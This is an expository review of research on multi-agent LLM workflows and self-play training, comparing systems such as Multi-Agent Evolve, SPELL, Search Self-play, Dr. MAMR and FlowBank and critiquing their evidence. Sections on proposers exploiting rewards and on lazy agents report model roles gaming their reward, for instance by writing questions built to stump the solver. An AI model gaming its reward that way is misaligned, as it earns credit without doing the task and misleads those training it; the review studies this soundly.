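*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger set of designs. AFlow, the task-level search method, normally keeps only the best workflow. The researchers kept them all, which gave them 28,568 working programs for 26 kinds of logic puzzle. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano without tools, and a program checked every answer.

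They looked for features of successful workflows in one set of searches, then tested those features on searches they had held back. The table gives the median difference in accuracy between workflows with and without each feature, on up to 13 kinds of puzzle where design features predicted accuracy reasonably well.

| Feature | Original searches | Held-back searches |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with a star | −3.6 points | −4.5 points |
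| Includes a shared document | +7.2 points | +13.5 points |
| Has longer prompts than the median | +7.3 points | +11.8 points |

In this study's version of a star, several agents work alone and an aggregator combines their answers once, so a critic among the agents has nothing to criticise. With a shared document, the agents take turns reading everything written so far and adding to it. In one pass by four agents, the second reads one contribution, the third two and the fourth three.

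The 13.5-point figure compares workflows that include a shared document with all those that don't, although the abstract presents it as an advantage over debate. Average accuracy across the whole collection was 23% for workflows with a shared document, 18% for those with debate and 16% for those with a star. Shared documents also cost about twice as much to run, at $0.25 against $0.13 per set of 20 puzzles.

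Cadet and colleagues conclude that the wording of prompts matters about as much as the choice of graph. A statistical model predicted 52% of the variation in accuracy without prompt features and 64% with them. The model also used information about the puzzles, so the 52% can't be attributed to the graph alone.

The workflows also come from a search that keeps improving its best designs rather than from a randomised experiment, so workflows with long prompts may already have been improved in other ways. Cadet and colleagues do not claim that prompt length itself raises accuracy. To separate the effects, researchers could change only the prompts in one test and only the links in another, starting from the same workflows.

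## Training one model in several roles through self-play

Unlike rewriting prompts or links, self-play changes the backbone. Copies of one model take different roles, such as writing questions and answering them, and training adjusts their shared weights based on how well each copy did. A model might write a variant of the rolling circle problem, attempt it several times and learn from the attempts that succeeded. People don't have to write the questions, but the system still needs a way to check which attempts succeeded.

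### Three meanings of role evolution

Researchers use "role evolution" for several different changes. The notation in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps separate them. An agent is a = (m, h), where m is the backbone and h is what surrounds it, including its prompts, tools and memory. A team also has a structure, Π, which covers its roles, links and division of labour. Evolution can therefore mean a change in m, h or Π.

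Most self-play systems change only m. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as a proposer of questions, a solver and a judge. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses similar roles for questions about long documents. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write and answer questions that require a search engine. In *Role-Agent* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), one model acts in a simulated environment and diagnoses its failures there. In all four, people wrote the role prompts, and training does not change them.

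| What changes | What stays fixed | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (m) | Role prompts and set of roles | Multi-Agent Evolve, SPELL, Search Self-play, Role-Agent |
| Role prompts (h) | Weights | SAGE, MorphAgent |
| Set of roles (Π) | Weights | AgentVerse, EvoAgent, MetaGen |

MetaGen belongs in two rows because it also rewrites prompts.

Some systems combine training with changes to the roles. According to Zong and colleagues, R3DM discovers roles from agents' behavior and adapts them as the agents learn. SkillMAS updates agents' skills and restructures the team when its records show a mismatch, and MetaAgent-X trains the designer of a workflow together with the agents that run it. These systems come close to self-play that revises its own roles. Rewriting the proposer's or judge's prompt during self-play would go further, but any gain would be harder to explain because the weights and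 instructions would change together.

### How Multi-Agent Evolve trains three roles

Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The proposer writes a question, either from scratch or by making a stored question harder.
2. The judge scores the question's quality. The solver attempts it five times, and the judge scores each answer.
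3. If the quality score is at least 0.7 out of 1, the question joins a pool.
4. The solver draws a question from the pool and answers it, and the judge scores the answer.
5. The judge draws a stored question and answer and scores them.
6. The system calculates a reward for each role and updates the shared weights.

The judge scores questions and answers from 1 to 10 using a rubric, without being given the correct answer. An answer with any factual or arithmetical error can score at most 3, and only a flawless one can score 8 or more. An unsolvable question can also score at most 3.

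The rewards are

R(proposer) = (quality + difficulty + format) / 3

R(solver) = (judge's score + format) / 2

R(judge) = format

Difficulty is 1 minus the average score of the solver's five answers. Format is 1 if the output marks exactly one question, answer or score in the required way, 0.5 if it marks several, and 0 otherwise. The judge's reward therefore depends only on the format of its score, not on its accuracy.

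Suppose the proposer writes three questions, all in the right format, and the system divides the judge's scores by ten:

| Question | Quality | Scores of the five answers | Difficulty | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many times longer is B's circumference than A's? | 0.9 | 0.9 each | 0.10 | 0.667 |
| The rolling circle problem | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.807 |
| The rolling circle problem without the circles' sizes | 0.2 | 0.2 each | 0.80 | 0.667 |

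The impossible question would receive the highest reward if only difficulty counted, but its low quality score cancels that advantage and keeps it out of the pool.

The system then compares each reward r with the average μ for that role and divides by the standard deviation σ:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is 0.713 and σ is 0.066, so the three questions receive −0.71, +1.41 and −0.71. The update makes the model more likely to write questions like the rolling circle problem and less likely to write ones like the other two.

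Such questions are useful because the solver gets them right only some of the time. A correct answer earns the solver (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95 and a wrong one earns 0.60, so training can favour reasoning that leads to 4 over reasoning that leads to 3. Training has few mistakes to discourage when a question is easy, and no correct answer to reinforce when it is impossible.

However, the proposer's reward is highest outside this middle ground, for a question that looks solvable to the judge but that the solver never solves. If the solver failed the rolling circle problem all five times, difficulty would rise to 0.8 and the proposer's reward to 0.90.

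### What Multi-Agent Evolve gained

Chen and colleagues tested the trained model on 22 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, reasoning and general knowledge. One version of the system started from 16 questions the model had written itself. The other versions started from 967 questions taken from existing training sets, without their answers.

| Method | Starting questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
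| Untrained model | – | 55.33% |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | None | 57.72% |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | 16 | 58.51% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 967, with answers | 53.87% |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, always adapting a stored question | 967 | 57.11% |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, always writing from scratch | 967 | 58.18% |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, an equal chance of either | 967 | 59.87% |

The best version gained 4.54 points, but its accuracy on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 35.5%, below the untrained model's 39.8%.

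The baselines are less informative than they look. Absolute Zero Reasoner, an earlier self-play system that checks its work in an environment such as a Python interpreter, trained for 100 steps. The settings for Multi-Agent Evolve list 300, so Absolute Zero Reasoner's 0.8-point deficit may reflect less training. Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the small and varied dataset. Reinforcement learning on the same 967 questions with their known answers would better test how much accuracy the model loses by relying on the judge's opinions.

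Chen and colleagues also switched off one component at a time in the best version:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 59.87% |
| No training of the solver role | 57.79% |
| No training of the proposer role | 57.90% |
| No training of the judge role | 57.24% |
| No format reward | 59.44% |
| No quality filter | 56.15% |

The model kept more than half of the gain when the solver role was not trained. All the roles share one set of weights, so practice at writing and judging questions also changes how the model answers them. Training the judge mattered most of the three roles, although it teaches only how to present a score. Without it, the system probably fell back on neutral values when it couldn't read the scores, which gave the other roles no information.

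The experiment doesn't show how much the accuracy of the judge's scores mattered. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou et al., 2026) describes research in which some models improved at mathematics even with spurious rewards, because training brought out reasoning they had already learned. Running Multi-Agent Evolve with random scores for the answers would test whether that happened here.

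### Where the correct answer comes from

The other three systems compare the model's work with something besides its own opinion of an answer.

| System | What counts as success | Source | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Agent Evolve | A high score from the judge | The same model's opinion | The judge makes the solver's mistake |
| SPELL | A match with a reference answer | The model, while reading selected documents | The reference answer is wrong |
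| Search Self-play | A match with an answer chosen in advance | Public training sets | The question has other valid answers |
| Role-Agent | Completing the task | The environment | The agent succeeds by luck |

SPELL gives its roles different information. The questioner reads a few documents from a larger collection and writes a question with a reference answer. The responder receives the whole collection and answers the question eight times. The verifier compares each response with the reference answer eight times and takes a majority vote. A response counts as correct if it contains the reference answer or the verifier accepts it, so a correct paraphrase can earn a reward.

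This makes judging easier. The verifier only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and the questioner had less text to search than the responder.

If s is the share of the eight responses that are correct, a valid question earns the questioner

exp[−(s − 0.5)² / 2σ²], with σ = 1/6

unless s is 0 or 1, in which case it earns nothing. Four correct responses out of eight earn 1, three earn 0.75, two earn 0.32 and one earns 0.08. Unlike the proposer in Multi-Agent Evolve, the questioner gains nothing from a question that the responder always fails.

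The preference for a success rate of one half comes from the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO compares each response only with the other responses to the same question. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one receives about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight get the same reward, every difference is zero and the responder learns nothing.

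Yang and colleagues argue that the formula also protects against wrong reference answers, because usually almost none or almost all of the responses will match a wrong answer. But if the responder repeats the questioner's mistake about half the time, the bad question earns the highest possible reward.

On six long-document benchmarks, SPELL raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 38.2% to 47.2%. Training on a fixed set of questions and answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger 2025 model, raised it to 45.9%, so most of the gain didn't require self-play. On the stronger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking (2025), SPELL added 2.0 points and the fixed set added nothing. This fits Yang and colleagues' argument that a fixed dataset becomes less useful as the model approaches the quality of the data, while a questioner can keep adjusting the difficulty.

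In Search Self-play, the proposer starts with an answer, such as the name "Dr. Will Boyd", searches for facts about him, and writes a question to which he is the answer. The solver must first answer the question from the documents the proposer found, without searching. If it succeeds, the system accepts the question, and the solver then tries it several times with a search engine but without those documents. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate.

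The model writes the questions, but the correct answers come from public training sets made by people, although Lu and colleagues describe the training as "without any supervision". On seven question-answering benchmarks, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 41.5% to 49.5%. It added only 1.8 points to the score of Search-R1-7B, which had already been trained on search tasks.

In this experiment, accuracy was lower when only one role was trained than when both were, at 44.2% with a fixed proposer and 41.7% with a fixed solver. With a fixed proposer, the solver soon earned about 90% of the available reward, and its scores on two outside benchmarks rose and then fell. Freezing the questioner in SPELL similarly lowered the average score from 47.2% to 42.6%.

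*π-Play* (2026) points out that such two-role systems reward the solver only for its final answer and discard the steps the proposer took to build the question, even though those steps show which searches would help. π-Play uses these steps to guide the solver token by token.

Role-Agent relies on the environment to decide whether a task succeeded. The tasks include text-based household chores in ALFWorld and purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop. After each action, the model predicts what it will observe next, and the system compares the prediction with what happened:

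R = R(task) × [1 + R(prediction)]

If the task reward is 1 and the prediction reward is 0.6, the total is 1.6. If the task reward is 0, the total is 0 regardless of the prediction, so the model gets no reward for correctly predicting its own failure.

The model also reads records of failed attempts and names the kind of mistake, such as picking up the wrong apple. The system then adds tasks that produced similar mistakes to the training set. Wang and colleagues call this second role playing the environment, although the model only helps choose training tasks, and the simulator still determines what happens and whether the agent succeeds.

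With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Role-Agent completed 90.9% of ALFWorld tasks and 71.9% of WebShop tasks. GiGPO, the training method it builds on, reached 86.7% and 65.0%. Without the diagnosis of failures, which is used to choose exercises, Role-Agent's scores fell to 87.5% and 66.9%, so this step accounted for most of the gain over GiGPO. Its ALFWorld success rate fell to 75.6% when the model had to predict ten steps ahead instead of two or three.

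Programming tests are another outside check. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes SSR, in which one model inserts bugs into software and then fixes them, and Self-Challenging, in which a model writes tasks with verifiable results and then attempts them.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

Suppose the solver in Multi-Agent Evolve answers 3 to the rolling circle problem four times and 4 once. If the judge also leaves out the extra turn, it might give each 3 a score of 0.9 and the 4 a score of 0.2. The solver then receives a reward of 0.95 for the wrong answer and 0.60 for the right one, so training reinforces the mistake. The question is also rated as easy, with a difficulty of only 0.24, which lowers the proposer's reward for writing similar questions.

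One of the solver's answers in the paper shows how hard such mistakes can be to notice. The task is to find how many colours a map with five regions needs. The solver cites the four colour theorem and uses four, but three are enough for this map. To catch the error, a judge would have to find the three-colour solution without help.

SPELL's verifier faces a similar risk, because it makes eight judgements and each is rewarded for agreeing with the majority. If the majority is wrong, training makes the verifier more consistently wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore train it mainly on cases where the majority agrees with the simple text match, and limit the number where they conflict.

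| Verifier | Average accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained, with the limit on conflicting cases | 47.2% |
| Not trained | 46.8% |
| Trained, without the limit | 45.7% |
| No verifier, text match only | 44.0% |

Training the verifier on its own majority votes was worse than not training it. Even with the safeguard, training added only 0.4 points. Most of the verifier's value came from recognising correct paraphrases, which the untrained model could already do.

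Yang and colleagues also replaced the text match with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, and found no significant overall improvement. A 7-billion-parameter model may therefore be good enough at comparing a response with a reference answer. This is weak evidence about the judge in Multi-Agent Evolve, which has no reference answer.

### When the proposer exploits the reward

A proposer can also learn to write questions that earn high rewards without teaching the solver anything useful. Chen and colleagues found that poor prompts and settings could lead their proposer to produce only open-ended writing tasks, after which the model did worse on most benchmarks. They capped the score for such questions at 3, so the quality filter keeps them out of the pool. Removing the filter eliminated 3.7 points of the system's 4.5-point gain.

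The judge's errors limit how well the filter works. One high-scoring question in the paper is about which salt solution is best for gargling while avoiding bitterness and keeping a neutral pH. Two of the four options combine salt, water and baking soda in similar proportions, with no clear reason to prefer either.

In Search Self-play, the proposer can exploit the check. If it has found five biographies, it can generate the question "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The question passes because the solver can easily answer it from those five documents. But a solver searching the whole collection cannot identify which five people the question refers to, so it fails and the proposer receives a high reward.

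Lu and colleagues made this harder by mixing unrelated documents into the check. If one of them was a biography of someone born earlier, the solver would give a different answer and the question would fail.

| Check on proposed questions | General questions | Questions needing several steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 36.7% |
| Proposer's documents only | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| With 1 unrelated document | 58.5% | 36.9% |
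| With 4 unrelated documents | 60.0% | 41.6% |
| With 7 unrelated documents | 57.8% | 35.9% |

The check clearly helped on general questions. The best number of unrelated documents is less certain, because the scores don't change steadily as the number rises, and Lu and colleagues chose four using the same benchmarks as for their main results. Too many unrelated documents can also confuse the solver and make it fail good questions.

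A model may already know an answer from its original training, so SPELL penalises questions that the model can answer without the documents. It also shows the questioner its three most recent solvable questions and asks for a harder one. Without this memory, question difficulty became erratic and average accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

### When one agent does all the work

Training can also undermine the division of labour between agents that work together on an answer. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues studied this in ReMA, a system with two fixed roles that share weights. A planner breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoner does the calculations. They alternate until they reach a final answer, and both learn only from whether it is correct.

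In many conversations, the reasoner returned a blank message or repeated the planner. Zhang and colleagues call an agent that does this lazy. They measured an agent's influence by blocking attention to that agent's message and calculating how much the model's prediction of the next message changed. During ReMA's training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after.

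Part of the cause is the training formula, which divides the weight of each turn by the number of turns, T. Suppose two conversations begin the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/6 in the long one, so the next move in the short conversation gets three times as much reinforcement. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training, so the formula favoured them.

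Zhang and colleagues write that the formula also penalises short failures less than long ones. Their equation actually penalises them more, because the larger weight on short conversations increases penalties as well as rewards. The bias towards short conversations therefore applies only to successes, which may be one reason correcting the formula didn't solve the whole problem.

Their system, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes. It removes the division by T. It adds a reward for messages that influence the next step, averaged over similar messages in other attempts so that the reward depends less on wording. It also lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards this if it makes the model more confident in a correct final answer or less confident in a wrong one.

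As printed, the influence formula gives a lower value to a message that makes the next step more likely, so anyone reproducing the method should check the sign. Like DyLAN's importance score, the influence reward can favour a persuasive mistake.

The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Backbone (2024) | One model, trained alone | Two roles, ReMA | Two roles, Dr. MAMR | Two roles, no training |
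|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.08% | 51.97% | 58.43% | 50.24% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 58.05% | 57.24% | 62.49% | 55.41% |

On four of the benchmarks, the 7B version of Dr. MAMR averaged 50.0%. The average fell to 45.0% with the division by T restored, to 43.6% without the influence reward, and to 47.2% without restarts.

Other systems address the problem by giving each role its own reward. WaltzRL, which Zong and colleagues describe, rewards a critic only if its suggestions improve its partner's next response, so a blank message earns no reward. Stronger-MAS extends GRPO to group results by agent and turn, according to *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026). MLC's differentiation term is meant to prevent a related failure, in which all the agents learn the same behaviour.

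### Whether the trained roles help at run time

The main results for Multi-Agent Evolve, SPELL, Search Self-play and Role-Agent show that training improved a single model. The proposer isn't needed when a user supplies the question, and SPELL's verifier can't check a new answer without a reference answer. The judge in Multi-Agent Evolve could rank several attempts at a new question, but training rewarded it only for producing readable scores, so there is little reason to expect it to judge better than before.

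The Dr. MAMR experiment does run the trained team on new questions. On both backbones, two roles trained with ReMA did worse than one trained model, while two roles trained with Dr. MAMR did better, by 3.4 and 4.4 points. Training can therefore produce a team that outperforms a single trained model, but only if it keeps both agents involved.

The size of that advantage is uncertain. The average gives AIME and AMC, which have only 30 and 40 questions, the same weight as the other benchmarks, and on the larger backbone Dr. MAMR scored slightly below the single model on MATH500 and GSM8K. The single model also wasn't trained to decide when to restart. Testing one that was would show whether the gain requires two roles.

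*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence with FlowRight. For each task, a generator designs a workflow by choosing agents, tools and skills from a pool, and other agents carry it out. FlowRight therefore changes the weights and also varies the set of roles from task to task. Its tasks come from existing datasets, so it isn't self-play in the narrow sense.

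FlowRight rewards a role for producing valid output, for a workflow that runs to the end and for a correct final answer. It also subtracts credit for failures that began in the role's own part of the workflow:

credit = −(components that caused a failure) / (components the role produced)

If the generator designs four components and one causes a failure, the generator's credit is −0.25, while an agent that ran only one of the other components is not penalized.

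The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model, on tasks made harder than the original datasets.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent with tools and skills, no training | 20.70% |
| Team, no training | 32.09% |
| Team, one role trained | 34.92% |
| Team, generator and executing agent trained together | 35.15% |
| Team, agent and its skill trained together | 36.15% |
| Team, several agents trained together | 37.12% |

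Training several agents together added 5.03 points, while training one role added 2.83. But the untrained team was already 11.4 points ahead of the single agent, so most of the team's advantage came from the workflow rather than from learned roles. The comparison also lacks a single agent trained on the same tasks, which was the strongest baseline in the Dr. MAMR experiment.

Some of what a model learns in a role seems to remain useful with different teammates. When Guo and colleagues put a trained 4B model in one role and untrained 9B models in the others, the team did better than a team of only untrained 9B models.

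## Whether the gains survive a fair comparison

Many experiments on adaptive teams compare a new system with a simpler one that uses less computation. SAGE makes up to 51 model calls where its single-model baseline makes one, and Zhang and colleagues did not test Meta-Debate against a vote among answers from the same number of calls. Such comparisons can show that a whole system works, but not that its roles or adaptation are the reason.

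A fair test gives both sides the same backbone, tools, scoring and computation. Computation is the hardest to equalise because there are several ways to count it. Suppose a question is 500 tokens long. A single agent reads it and writes 1,000 tokens. Three agents take turns, each reading the question and everything written so far, then writing 300 tokens. The team makes three calls instead of one and reads 500 + 800 + 1,100 = 2,400 tokens instead of 500, but it writes 900 tokens instead of 1,000. A test that equalises only written tokens therefore favours the team, and one that equalises the number of calls may favour the single agent.

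### One workflow per question or a few reusable ones

In *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (January 2026), Wang and colleagues tested how much a system gains by designing a new workflow for each question. They compared the five best workflows that AFlow found for each benchmark with ScoreFlow, which trains a generator to write a workflow for every question.

| Benchmark | Best reusable workflow | New workflow per question | Coverage, best workflow run five times | Coverage, five best workflows |
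|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 90.30% | 91.48% | 92.45% | 93.87% |
| HumanEval | 99.24% | 98.91% | 99.24% | 100.00% |
| GSM8K | 96.58% | 97.79% | 96.87% | 97.35% |
| MATH | 82.92% | 84.35% | 83.39% | 87.04% |

Designing a workflow for each question raised scores by 1.2 to 1.4 points on three benchmarks and lowered them by 0.3 on HumanEval. This is a small improvement given the extra generation required.

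Wang and colleagues go further and argue that a few reusable workflows, or even repeated runs of one, provide most of the benefit. The coverage figures don't establish this, because they assume a selector that always picks the right attempt. On MATH, picking one of the five workflows at random would score 79.84%, which is worse than always using the best one. A perfect selector would score 4.1 points more than the best workflow, and a selector would need about a third of that gain to match ScoreFlow.

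The comparison also gives the workflows five attempts and ScoreFlow only one, and ScoreFlow's coverage would rise too if it ran five times. Even with this advantage, five runs of the best workflow covered fewer questions on GSM8K and MATH than ScoreFlow answered correctly. The five different workflows also covered fewer on GSM8K.

The repeated runs are more useful as a control for luck. On MATH, five runs of one workflow averaged 82.81%, and 83.39% of questions were solved by at least one run, a gain of only 0.6 points. Five different workflows averaged 79.84%, and 87.04% of questions were solved by at least one workflow, a gain of 7.2 points. The workflows therefore differ in which questions they solve more than repeated runs of one workflow do, although small changes in wording may account for some of this.

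Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBank*, tried to turn such coverage into accuracy. They agree that generating a workflow for every question is often wasteful, but object to using the same one for every question. Their system works in three stages:

1. It searches for workflows that solve questions the others miss. A question that s existing workflows solve has a weight of 1/(1 + s), so one that no workflow solves counts five times as much as one that four solve.
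2. It keeps the smallest set of workflows that reaches 96% of the whole pool's coverage on the training questions.
3. For a new question, a graph neural network predicts how well each workflow in the set would do, taking cost into account, and the system runs the one with the highest predicted value.

With GPT-4o mini running the workflows, FlowBank averaged 73.40% on five benchmarks, compared with 70.40% for AFlow and 69.51% for ScoreFlow. It also cost 15% less to run than AFlow and 30% less than ScoreFlow. On AMC, accuracy rose from 61.07% with one workflow to 67.94% with a choice of five. The AMC result is better evidence for choosing a workflow for each question than the comparison with AFlow, because both versions use FlowBank's own search.

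The gap between the actual selector and a perfect one is still large. On MATH, the results were:

| Workflows to choose from | Actual selector | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|
| Set chosen from AFlow's search | 67.69% | 79.01% |
| Set with the highest individual accuracy | 67.90% | 80.66% |
| FlowBank's set | 69.34% | 83.74% |
| Whole pool | 68.11% | 92.04% |

Giving the selector the whole pool raised the highest possible accuracy by 8.3 points but lowered the actual accuracy by 1.2 points, so a designer who judged the pool by coverage alone would choose the less accurate version.

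FlowBank also outscores self-consistency, 73.40% to 61.49%, at a similar cost. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the self-consistency baseline scored 50.93%, while a single call with a better prompt scored 64.03%. A vote over several answers to the better prompt would be a harder test for FlowBank.

### One model playing every role

A homogeneous team may not need separate agents at all. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* gives a proposition about when one model can reproduce such a team in a single conversation. At each step, the model receives the role prompt of the agent whose turn it is, along with the history that agent would have seen. The proposition has three conditions:

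- Tools have the same effects whenever they receive the same input.
- The choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history and the tools' results.
- The model's output is deterministic, or both versions use the same random numbers.

Under these conditions, the complete transcripts H have the same probability distribution:

H(single) =ᵈ H(multi)

The proof is by induction on the steps. Both versions start with the same question. If their transcripts match up to some step, both then call the same model with the same role prompt and history, so the next message has the same distribution in both.

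The proposition is about separate agents, not roles. The single model still follows each role prompt in order, so a workflow can be useful even if one model carries it out.

Running everything in one conversation can also save money. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed in a KV cache, and can reuse them as the conversation grows. Suppose three agents take turns on a 1,000-token question, each reading everything so far and adding 500 tokens. Separate agents process 1,000 + 1,500 + 2,000 = 4,500 input tokens. A single conversation processes 1,000 + 500 + 500 = 2,000, because it doesn't process the earlier text again.

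Xu and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-4o mini on workflows from AFlow and from their own task-level search method, OneFlow. In OneFlow, one model proposes changes to a workflow and another looks for ways to reduce its cost. The search maximises α · P − β · C, where P is performance, C is cost, and α and β are their weights. This objective favours workflows with fewer agents and longer prompts.

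| Benchmark | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

Moving to one agent raised OneFlow's average by 0.4 points and lowered AFlow's by 1.2. The clearest difference was on HotpotQA, where AFlow's score fell from 72.1 to 68.4.

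This may be because the experiment, unlike the proposition, lets the single agent see every earlier message, including messages that the workflow would have hidden from some roles. If three agents are supposed to answer independently before a vote, a single agent writing all three answers sees the first before it writes the second. The extra context can also help, and Xu and colleagues attribute OneFlow's small gains to it.

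OneFlow's HotpotQA scores were identical, and so was the cost, at $0.278. The identical cost suggests that OneFlow's workflow for this benchmark already had only one agent, so the scores are probably not evidence either way.

Merging the agents into one cut the total cost across the six benchmarks from $6.28 to $4.09 for AFlow and from $2.14 to $1.71 for OneFlow. Switching from AFlow to OneFlow's simpler workflow saved more than merging the agents did. The single-agent costs are estimates that assume ideal cache reuse. On Qwen-3 8B, where the researchers could measure speed directly, one agent running AFlow's workflow took 53.5 seconds per HumanEval problem, only slightly less than the 55.0 for separate agents, but it was more accurate (90.5% against 86.8%).

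### Six team designs and one agent

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published team designs with a single agent in a common framework, BenchAgent. Every system used GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and the same questions, tools, answer formats and scoring. The single agent could take up to 15 steps, plus 10 for a search helper. The teams used the same agent with the same limits but could call it more than once, so computation was not equal. Fu and colleagues did record each system's token use.

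They ran each system three times on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, reading, programming and following instructions.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | 30,037 |
| Single agent | 76.65% | 23,713 |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | 8,654 |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | 11,635 |

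EvoAgent, which adds newly written experts to a draft answer, beat the single agent in all three runs but used 1.27 times as many tokens. The five fixed designs scored lower than the single agent in every run. Three of them used far fewer tokens, so they might still be useful when tokens are limited.

EvoAgent gave about 101 more correct answers per run than the single agent. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) accounted for 65 of these, with EvoAgent scoring 94.6% against 78.3%. On the other nine benchmarks combined, its lead was only 1.2 points. It did worse than the single agent on competition mathematics, scoring 62.8% against 67.7% on MATH and 36.7% against 48.9% on the 2025 AIME.

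Extra tokens can't explain the gain on BBH, because EvoAgent used a third fewer tokens than the single agent. On MATH, it used three times as many as the single agent and still did worse. The expert prompts may have improved the reasoning on BBH, but the format of the final answers may also have mattered. Accuracy on BBH ranged from 53.0% to 94.6% across the seven systems, a wide range for systems that share a model. As with MetaGen, replacing the generated experts with general-purpose assistants would help separate these explanations.

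EvoAgent's lead disappeared on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web searches, files and other tools:

| System | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Jarvis | 46.7% | 26.1% |
| Single agent | 37.6% | 30.9% |
| EvoAgent | 36.4% | 24.2% |

With GPT-4.1, Jarvis, which has a controller that plans the work and assigns subtasks, led all the systems and used 28% fewer tokens than the single agent. With Qwen3-32B, the single agent beat all six teams, so the best design here depended on the model. Each result comes from one run, and EvoAgent's deficit with GPT-4.1 was only two tasks.

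Fu and colleagues also ran Claude Code with GPT-4.1 on the GAIA tasks. It created agents as it worked and solved 66.7% of the tasks, using about 53,000 tokens per task compared with 332,000 for Jarvis. This is the paper's most promising result for roles written at run time, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Claude Code differed from Jarvis in its software, step limits and way of grouping tasks, and any of these could explain the gain. It also did better on the hardest level than on the easiest (69.2% against 60.4%), which is unusual and should be checked with a second run.

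A team of agents can lose accuracy by replacing correct answers with wrong ones. In ChatEval, agents discuss an answer before the system gives a final one. On 371 GSM8K questions from one run, the final answer corrected the first agent's mistake 6 times and replaced its correct answer with a wrong one 36 times. In one case, the correct answer was still in the agents' messages but did not reach the final output. Better roles would not fix such an error unless the system also became better at preserving correct answers.

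### Voting without a debate

A gain from debate could come from collecting several answers or from revising them. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated these effects by comparing a majority vote taken before any discussion with the result after a debate.

They used five agents with the same backbone on seven benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
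|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote before any debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds, all agents linked | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds, all agents linked | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The comparison gave debate an advantage because debate used 15 calls and voting used five. Each agent in the two-round debate answered once and then revised its answer twice.

Voting's lead on Qwen comes from one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the two-round debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. On Llama, voting stayed about 2.5 points ahead even with arithmetic excluded. These results are stronger evidence that debate adds little to voting than that it usually does harm.

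Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Each agent has a weight α for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After reading the other agents' answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer.

Suppose an agent has a total weight of 10, of which 4 is on the correct answer. It answers correctly with probability 0.4. It then reads answers from five agents that are also right with probability 0.4, so it expects to see two correct answers. Its expected probability after the update is

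(4 + 2) / (10 + 5) = 0.4

In a particular debate, the agent's probability rises to 8/15 if it sees four correct answers and falls to 4/15 if it sees none. On average, the probability stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

Voting can improve accuracy without changing any agent's answer. If agents are more likely to give the correct answer than any other, a large enough vote will almost always select it, even if each agent is right less than half the time. But if they are most likely to give a particular wrong answer, as they may be on the rolling circle problem, adding votes makes the team more likely to choose that answer.

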